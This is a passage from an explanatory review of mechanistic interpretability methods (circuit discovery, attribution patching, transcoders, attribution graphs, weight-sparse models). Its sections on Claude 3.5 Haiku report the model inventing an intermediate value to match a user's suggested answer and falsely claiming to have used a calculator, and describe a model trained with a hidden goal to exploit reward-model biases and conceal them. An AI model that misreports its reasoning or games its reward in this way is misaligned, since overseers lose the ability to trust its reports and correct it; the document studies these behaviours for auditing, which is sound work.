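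The researchers also tested a smaller circuit without the negative heads, the backups and some of the weaker heads. It was more faithful than the full circuit, coming within 0.1 of the model. But it proved less complete when they removed random sets or whole types of head. Both circuits did about equally badly under the harder search.

### What the circuit leaves out

The nodes of the circuit are all attention heads, but its 87% score depends on MLPs that the researchers left running. Ablating the first MLP reverses the model's preference between the names. Ablating any other single MLP does little harm, but ablating all the others together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The MLPs therefore contribute something essential that the explanation does not describe. Wang and colleagues also did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

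This is therefore not an end-to-end explanation in the sense used here, although it did suggest where the model would go wrong. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of John instead lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit.

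### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into three steps. A researcher picks a behaviour, with prompts and a measure for it, then decides how finely to divide the model, and then patches repeatedly to remove the parts that don't matter to the behaviour. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step.

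ACDC begins with every connection, or edge, between components and works from the output back towards the input. It replaces the activity on one edge with activity from a corrupted prompt and measures how far the remaining circuit's predictions are from the model's. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. ACDC deletes the edge for good if

D(without the edge) − D(with the edge) < τ,

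where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. With τ at 0.01, an edge whose removal raises the divergence from 0.050 to 0.053 goes, and one whose removal raises it to 0.080 stays.

ACDC did well on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit. On the indirect object task, ACDC missed the negative heads unless the threshold was very low. Conmy and colleagues also found that results could change a lot with the measure and the corrupted prompts, and in one case with the order in which ACDC tested the edges.

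Testing edges one by one is slow because each test needs a new run of the model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a.

Here a is a component's activation vector, m is the logit difference, and the last term is the slope of m with respect to a on the corrupted run. The estimate is a first-order approximation because it treats the slope as constant between the two activations. The effect it approximates is not yet on the common scale. The estimate requires one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find slopes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four runs, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

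The approximation fails when the slope changes along the way. If m equals 4a − 2a² and patching moves a from 0 to 1, the slope at the start predicts a rise of 4, but the true rise is 2. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found errors like this in a small model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice their size, but ranking edges by these estimates still recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. The comparison is imperfect because it assumes that the circuits people found by hand are correct. Syed and colleagues suggest running attribution patching first and ACDC on what remains.

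Overestimates do little harm if a researcher then checks the leading candidates by exact patching. Nanda worries more about important components that seem not to matter, because nobody will check them. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of failure that cause such misses. A common improvement, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the two activations. In the example above, five evenly spaced points give the correct average slope of 2.

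### Causal scrubbing

All of these methods look for the parts of a network that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish this exploration from confirming an explanation, and give causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, as an example of a confirmatory test. Causal scrubbing is stricter than a test of behavioural faithfulness because it also tests the explanation's claims about what each part does.

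If the S-inhibition heads pass on only which name is repeated and where it first appeared, their output for the sentence about Mary and John should be interchangeable with their output for "When Alice and John went to the park, John gave a ring to". If swapping the two lowers the logit difference, the heads also pass on something else. A full test makes such swaps throughout the circuit at once and replaces all activations that should be irrelevant under the explanation with activations from random prompts.

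A vague explanation passes the test more easily. If the explanation is only that a head's output depends on the whole sentence, it allows no swaps with other sentences, so it can't fail the test. A good score therefore means little unless the explanation is also specific.

### Where automated discovery stands

Until 2025, papers on circuit discovery mostly used their own tasks and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a common benchmark with four tasks (indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four main models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. For each circuit C they calculate

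f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. They do this for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and combine the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f over all sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average of |1 − f|, and 0 is best.

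A circuit without negative heads can prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which raises the CPR but makes the circuit a worse copy of the model. One leading method reached a CPR of 3.20 on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B. The CMD is the better metric for explaining what the model does.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight newer methods for finding circuits. The table gives CMD scores for some old and new methods. The last column instead shows how often each method ranks a true edge above a false one in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, so higher is better in that column.

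| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Indirect objects, Llama-3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
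| Filtering out edges with unstable effects (2025) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| Scoring whole paths (2025) | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

Exact patching does surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they lacked the resources to run it on enough examples, and because testing edges one at a time is a poor guide to the effect of removing many together. The method closest to tracing a complete causal path scores whole routes from input to output. It matched the best methods on GPT-2 small but did little better than random edges on Qwen. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure.

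The CMD is a poor measure of small circuits, even when its scores are low enough to look close to perfect, as they are on indirect objects. It averages evenly over all circuit sizes, so circuits with up to 1% of the edges could reproduce none of the behaviour and add only about 0.01 to a method's score. Small circuits are the ones a person could hope to understand. On the model with a known circuit, even the best method ranked a false edge above a true one about 19% of the time.

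A faithful circuit may also combine several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed sums with questions about which object is in which box and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1 8B. The circuit scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, where a score of 1 matches the full model. Circuits found for each task separately did not transfer to the other task. The one for sums scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes scored 0.12 on sums. The mixed circuit contained two mechanisms, but this could not be seen from its high scores.

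Rai and colleagues then made variants of single tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect object sentences or changing their grammar. They compared 21 pairs of indirect object variants across three models. In only 3 pairs did each variant's circuit work on the other variant. In 14 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 4 neither did. A circuit found with one set of templates may therefore explain those templates but not the task in general. To address this, they group prompts that seem to use the same edges and find a circuit for each group.

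*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a method designed to be faster by using no interventions. It records activations on many prompts and fits each component as a weighted sum of earlier ones, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The remaining weights become the edges of the circuit. On 16 small models with known circuits and on the indirect object task, CircuitLasso matched the accuracy of attribution patching in less time.

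The method is fast, but its edges are correlations. Like the probes in the earlier two-feature example, the fit can't separate two components that always rise and fall together. Yin and colleagues therefore aim to find which components depend on which, rather than how large each causal effect is. They developed the method mainly for sparse autoencoder features, which are so numerous that testing every connection by intervention is impractical.

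## Tracing paths between learned features

The circuits described so far connect whole attention heads and leave the MLPs unexplained. Heads and MLPs are also coarse units, since each takes part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers would therefore like to build circuits from features, and in March 2025 Anthropic published a method for doing so one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which produces attribution graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

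### Why sparse autoencoders are not enough

A sparse autoencoder breaks down the activations at one point in a model into features, but it does not describe how the model turns them into later features. An MLP usually lies between the two points, and each feature affects a great many of its neurons, which each set negative values to zero separately.

Suppose a neuron computes max(0, a + c − 3), where a and c are the strengths of two earlier features, and a is 2. If c is 5, removing a lowers the output from 4 to 2. If c is 2, removing a lowers the output from 1 to 0. If c is 0, removing a changes nothing. The effect of a therefore depends on c, which varies with the rest of the prompt.

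Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates another feature after an MLP. Patching can establish this for one prompt, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature or whether Polish ones always do.

Their solution is the transcoder, a wider and sparser substitute for an MLP. It reads the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output:

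z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and z lists the features' strengths. Each feature has an encoder vector e (a row of W_enc), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector d (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the residual stream. The b terms are constants. Training penalises the squared error of the prediction and the total strength of the features.

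The direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is then

z_i × (d_i · e_j).

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), which uses transcoders on image models, explains that this works because the input to a later feature, like a logit, is a sum of earlier contributions to the residual stream. Only z_i depends on the prompt, while the product d_i · e_j is fixed after training and so describes the connection for all inputs. An attention head can also carry the contribution to another token, and the amount then depends on how strongly the head attends.

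The weights alone can suggest what a feature means. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the tokens with the strongest direct effect on one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are parts of surnames, mostly Polish ones. Transcoder features seem about as easy to interpret as those of sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, the researchers saw a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features.

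### Building the replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ,

where a_k lists the activations of the features that read layer k, and D_(k→ℓ) holds the vectors those features write into layer ℓ. The researchers train all the layers together to keep both the prediction errors and the number of active features low.

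Letting each feature write to many layers makes the circuits shorter, because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1, but it also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model contains that loop, the shorter circuit misdescribes the model.

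The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model had an error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

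The next step is to build a replacement model by swapping every MLP in the original model for the transcoder's predictions, while the attention heads run as before. In the 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases by choosing prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor substitute for it. The two disagree partly because errors in early layers feed into later ones.

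For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which stays closer to the original. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns, so each head keeps the weights it gave to each token in that run. They also freeze the divisors in normalisation, the rescaling step omitted from the earlier formula for a layer. At every layer and token, they add an error node that supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. If the MLP outputs (5, 2) and the transcoder predicts (4, 2.5), the error node adds (1, −0.5).

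The local replacement model is built to give exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way. An error node has no inputs in the graph, so a researcher cannot trace a path back past it.

### From edges to a readable graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features at each token, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. With attention and normalisation frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

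A_(s→t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ (d_(s,ℓ))ᵀ J_ℓ e_t.

- a_s is the activation of the source feature on this prompt.
- d_(s,ℓ) is the vector that s writes into the MLP output of layer ℓ. The sum Σ_ℓ runs from the layer where s reads the stream to the last layer before t.
- J_ℓ is a matrix that combines all the routes from the source's token after layer ℓ to the target's token at the layer where t reads. A route can follow the residual stream or pass through attention heads, but not through MLPs.
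- e_t is the encoder vector of the target feature.
- The raised T indicates that d is a row, so the product is a single number.

For an embedding or error node, the formula has no a_s, because the node's vector already has its full size. The total input to the target, apart from any constant, is the sum of its incoming edges:

h_t = Σ_s A_(s→t).

The feature's value is h_t if h_t exceeds a threshold learned in training, and 0 otherwise. In an example with invented numbers, the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and a feature at the last token raises the logit of "Austin".

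| Source | Activation | Weight, summed over layers | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9 | 3.6 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 2.4 |
| "List of cities" feature | 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.7 |
| Total input | | | 5.7 |

With a threshold of 2.5, the feature's activation is 5.7. Without the "Texas" edge, the input would be 2.1 and the feature would be off. The error node contributes 0.7, which nobody can explain.

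Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They measure influence by taking the absolute value of every edge and scaling the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, the absolute values sum to 7.7, so "Texas" supplies 3.6/7.7, or 47%, of the input to the "Austin" feature. If that feature in turn supplies half the input to the logit, "Texas" has an influence of 0.47 × 0.5, or about 0.23, by this route. With the scaled edges in a matrix A, the influence over routes of every length is

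B = A + A² + A³ + …

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes, which is often still hundreds, and roughly a five-hundredth of the edges.

To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. They then group features with similar roles into supernodes. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, three features responded to different forms of the word "digital", but only the word's first letter mattered. The researchers group features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes automating part of the grouping.

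Because the graph describes the replacement model, researchers finish by testing it on the original model. They suppress a supernode and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Setting its features to zero often has too little effect, so they instead set each feature to a negative multiple of its normal value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

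Some of the changes the graph predicts are bound to occur. Suppose the graph has a path from A to B to C to the output. The experiment holds the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer. If B reads the residual stream within that range, suppressing A must affect B as predicted, so only the changes in C and the output test the graph. The researchers usually try several layers and use the one with the largest effect, which also makes the test more lenient. In a broader check on 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and compared the effects on later features with the influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

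### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the prompt about Dallas with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that Austin is the state's capital, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the graph. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. These two groups together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The other route consists of direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

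Suppressing features in the original model had the predicted effects. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

In a more specific test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California, so a later part of the model must use the state to find the capital. Some swaps with places that are not US states needed much stronger activation, which suggests that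 those features fit the circuit less well.

A probe could have shown that the model represents Texas, and patching could have shown that this representation affects the output. The graph also showed where the "Texas" features get their input and what they activate. Nobody had to guess the intermediate step, although in this case it would have been easy to guess.

Other case studies gave less obvious results. Haiku completed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, and suppressing "rabbit" made it write a line ending in "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that one path estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit from 6 and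 9. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed only the last digit of the answer, from 95 to 98.

### Working backwards from a user's hint

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required finding cos(23423), which it cannot do reliably, and multiplying the result by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it.

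In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's answer. Features for the 4 in the hint and for multiplication by 5 activated features for dividing 4 by 5, and these led to 0.8. Suppressing any of these groups weakened the ones after it, and suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

The researchers then changed the hint. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning always ended at the answer the user suggested. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, it reached the correct answer whatever the hint. This test shows that the hint can affect the answer, and it doesn't require looking inside the model. The graph also shows how the hint affects the answer. The model worked backwards from the suggested answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it.

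The researchers chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, so the result does not show that the method would find similar reasoning in an ordinary conversation. The graph also does not show why the model attended to the hint, because the researchers froze the attention patterns.

When the user gave no hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so the model seemed to be guessing. This conclusion is less secure because the graph is incomplete and could have missed a calculation.

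### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The training data for this chatbot described a fictional study of biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It then began to exploit others that the data had only described.

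The researchers trained a new cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only the kind of text the model had seen before its chatbot training. One feature fired almost exclusively on text about the fictional study or the biases it described. But it also fired in all 100 of the short user-assistant conversations they tested. When they gave the model the same 100 questions without the conversation format, the feature fired once.

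A monitor that only checked whether this feature was active would therefore raise an alarm in every conversation. The graphs helped show when the feature affected the answer. After writing a poem, the model often added a second verse about the task, which was one of the biases it had not been trained to exploit. In the graph, the conversation format activated the bias features, which combined with poetry features to activate features for adding something to a finished text. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

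Of 50 sampled responses to a question about law schools, 42% included advice to call the emergency services and another 56% included advice to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

The model also recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup, a bias it had been trained to show. The path through the bias features was weak, and most of the support came from features for ordinary cooking. This suggests that training had also taught the model a direct habit of recommending chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". Knowing only that the features were active would not have distinguished the general goal from the specific habit.

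This was easier than auditing an unfamiliar model because the researchers knew about the goal from the start. The transcoder's training data also included the documents about the fictional study, which helped them identify the features.

### Where the graphs fail

By their own judgement, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among these successes. Even in those cases, they think the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

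Frozen attention is a major cause of failure. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph contains a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attends to that word. Circuits of attention heads explain this better because they include the induction heads that find the earlier "Aunt". Likewise, when Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how the model recognised the right option.

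Error nodes can also hide most of a computation. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Of the influence on that answer, 61% came from the prompt's tokens through features, and the rest came from error nodes. The problem was much worse when Haiku refused a request, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had caused the refusal.

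The graphs normally show only active features, yet a model's behaviour can depend on a feature being off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default when someone asks it a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why Haiku confidently invents an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such comparisons work only if the researcher already suspects which one will help, which weakens one of the method's main advantages.

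Features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all of them. Each feature seemed to cover only some of the contexts in which the word appears. Grouping features by hand hides this problem within one graph but makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism. More basically, a transcoder may predict the MLP outputs accurately while using different steps from the model's own.

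### Open tools and replications

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software that lets others make attribution graphs for open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe the library in *circuit-tracer* (2025). It works with models of up to 14 billion parameters and needs only a prompt and an existing set of transcoders. For each target in the local replacement model, one backward pass gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node. Users can also make graphs on the website Neuronpedia without writing code. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders.

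In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a post reporting replications. Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model than Haiku, also used "Texas" features to get from Dallas to Austin, alongside a shortcut. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally explained more of the influence on the output than transcoders trained separately for each layer, even with the same number of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of the Haiku case studies with ordinary neurons and obtained similar results.

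A task with a known mechanism is a harder test. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small and made a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". This prompt is a version of a task on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The replacement model matched GPT-2's tokens 59% of the time, and the graph contained features that promoted larger numbers.

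However, many of these features behaved differently from the neurons. One was active only for starting years from about 06 to 14 and suppressed years above about 30. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help in choosing a later year. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues attribute the features' narrowness to the way sparse transcoders represent computation. The replication therefore recovered relevant parts of the computation but not the same description of it.

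The joint post compares an attribution graph to a record of one run of a program. Such a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the graphs split this structure into many separate features for particular combinations of numbers. Comparing graphs across many prompts might reveal the general algorithm.

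Researchers have also applied circuit tracing to other models and questions. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) applies it to models that handle several languages, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that take both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses attribution graphs to correct a colour bias in image generators. In one of them, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, changing features chosen from the graph corrected the bias more often than changing features that were only active at the same time. Changing the chosen features also destroyed the object in the picture less often, though it still did so in a third of cases. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies circuit tracing to linear probes, which people can use to monitor a model without knowing how it computes the information the probes detect.

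### Bringing attention into the graph

Four months after the original papers, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention patterns. A head decides how much to attend from one token (the query) to another (the key) by first calculating a score from the activations at both. If features make up those activations, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

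score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W v_j) + terms for constants and errors,

where a_i and v_i are the activation and direction of a feature at the query token, a_j and v_j are those of a feature at the key token, and W is a matrix of the head's weights. If two features have activations of 2 and 3 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge, so researchers know which heads to examine.

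In the example about Aunt Sally, one set of heads copies information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which marks Sally as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles, and so attend to "Sally". When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the information these heads use to select a token, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This supplies the missing explanation in more detail than the simple rule for induction heads.

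For multiple-choice questions, the heads attend to an option partly because a "correct answer" feature is active there. Kamath and colleagues traced this feature back to information about the end of the Second World War, but error nodes hid how the model had combined that information.

The researchers were more surprised by how the model answered a question about whether a banana is yellow. Some heads respond when the object and colour match, and others respond when they don't. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of this. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

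To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. This made effects through MLPs nonlinear again, the problem that transcoders had solved. They had also tried replacing attention layers with sparse features, but the errors accumulated across layers and error nodes dominated the graphs. A token's score doesn't fully explain the attention it receives, because that attention partly depends on the other tokens' scores.

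Other groups are trying different solutions. Neuronpedia offers graphs for the open model Qwen3-1.7B that include interpretable attention features alongside transcoders, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further to make its attention sparse before building the graph.

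## Sparse models, weight decomposition and single neurons

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, with error nodes for whatever the replacement gets wrong. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to trace circuits through a model's own parts. A team at OpenAI trained language models with few enough connections for people to follow. Researchers at Apollo Research, and later at Goodfire, worked on splitting an ordinary model's weights into separate mechanisms. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had never needed to replace neurons with learned features.

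### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every channel of the residual stream (each channel is one number in the stream), so tracing a neuron's output means considering thousands of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of these connections while training small transformers on Python code. After each update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so this limit favours models that keep each concept in one place.

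The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each of several simple tasks, such as choosing between two possible next tokens in a line of code. They gave every node a switch. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a point at which a component reads from or writes to the stream. Switching a node off replaces its activity with its average activity over the training text. With the model's weights fixed, they trained the switches to leave on as few nodes as possible while keeping the error on the task below a set limit. The circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

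One of the tasks is to close a string. Python programmers can open a string with a single or a double quotation mark, but they have to close it with the same kind. The circuit works as follows:

1. The embedding puts the two kinds of opening mark in different channels. Two neurons in the first MLP combine these channels. One responds to either kind of mark, and the other separates them, with a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
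2. At the point where the string should end, an attention head in a later layer uses the "any quotation mark" signal to attend to the opening mark. It copies the "which kind" signal from there.
3. The unembedding turns a positive signal into a higher logit for the double mark, and a negative signal into a higher logit for the single one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head's score is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for each of nine other tokens. The head then puts e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of its attention on the mark, so a signal of strength 1 is copied with strength 0.94. If the final matrix multiplies this by 4, the logit of the double mark is 3.8 higher than that of the single mark, which makes the double mark about 43 times as likely. If the string had opened with a single mark, the signal would be −1 and the single mark would be more likely instead.

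This is an end-to-end explanation, with a handful of parts, for one narrow set of inputs. It includes the MLP, which the 26-head circuit for indirect objects left unexplained. Such a circuit can also suggest where a model will fail. Another task requires the model to close a nested list with the right number of brackets, and its circuit estimates the depth by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding tokens. The average shrinks as the list gets longer, so the researchers expected long lists to cause mistakes, and they did.

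Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. Gao and colleagues could make a circuit as accurate as they liked by allowing more edges. When they ablated only the few nodes in a circuit, performance on the task fell severely. It would have fallen less if other components had compensated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

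For a given size, a model with fewer nonzero weights predicts text less well. Larger sparse models improve the trade-off between capability and simple circuits, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing the simple circuits. Current chips also handle sparse matrices inefficiently. Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, which rules out training a leading model this way.

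Since people will go on using dense models, Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models with bridges, which are maps that convert the activations at each layer of one model into those of the other. They take an existing dense model and train a sparse model and the bridges together, so that combining some layers from each model still produces good predictions. They can then alter a channel they understand in the sparse model, carry the change across and see whether the dense model responds as expected. The results are preliminary and concern simple tasks. Like a transcoder, a bridged sparse model is a stand-in, and it may take different steps from the model it imitates.

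A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines whether a single weight can have a meaning of its own. It covers OpenAI's sparse coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation, far more than in the dense ones. Zero weights need no explanation, so in this sense most of a sparse model's weights are accounted for. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a list of explained weights isn't enough to identify which of them produced a particular answer.

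### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an already trained model, not its activations. A model has the same weights for every input, but it probably doesn't need all of them each time. For example, the part of the weights that stores the capital of France is unlikely to matter when the model closes a Python string. The aim is to write the weights as a sum of components, only a few of which the model needs for any one input.

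As an example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and every input it receives is a multiple of (1, 1) or of (1, −1). The matrix is the sum of two simpler ones:

- A, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2);
- B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

On the input (1, 1), A gives (4, 4) and B gives (0, 0). On (1, −1), A gives (0, 0) and B gives (2, −2), so each input needs only one component. Splitting the matrix into its two columns would also reproduce it exactly, but each of these inputs would then need both components.

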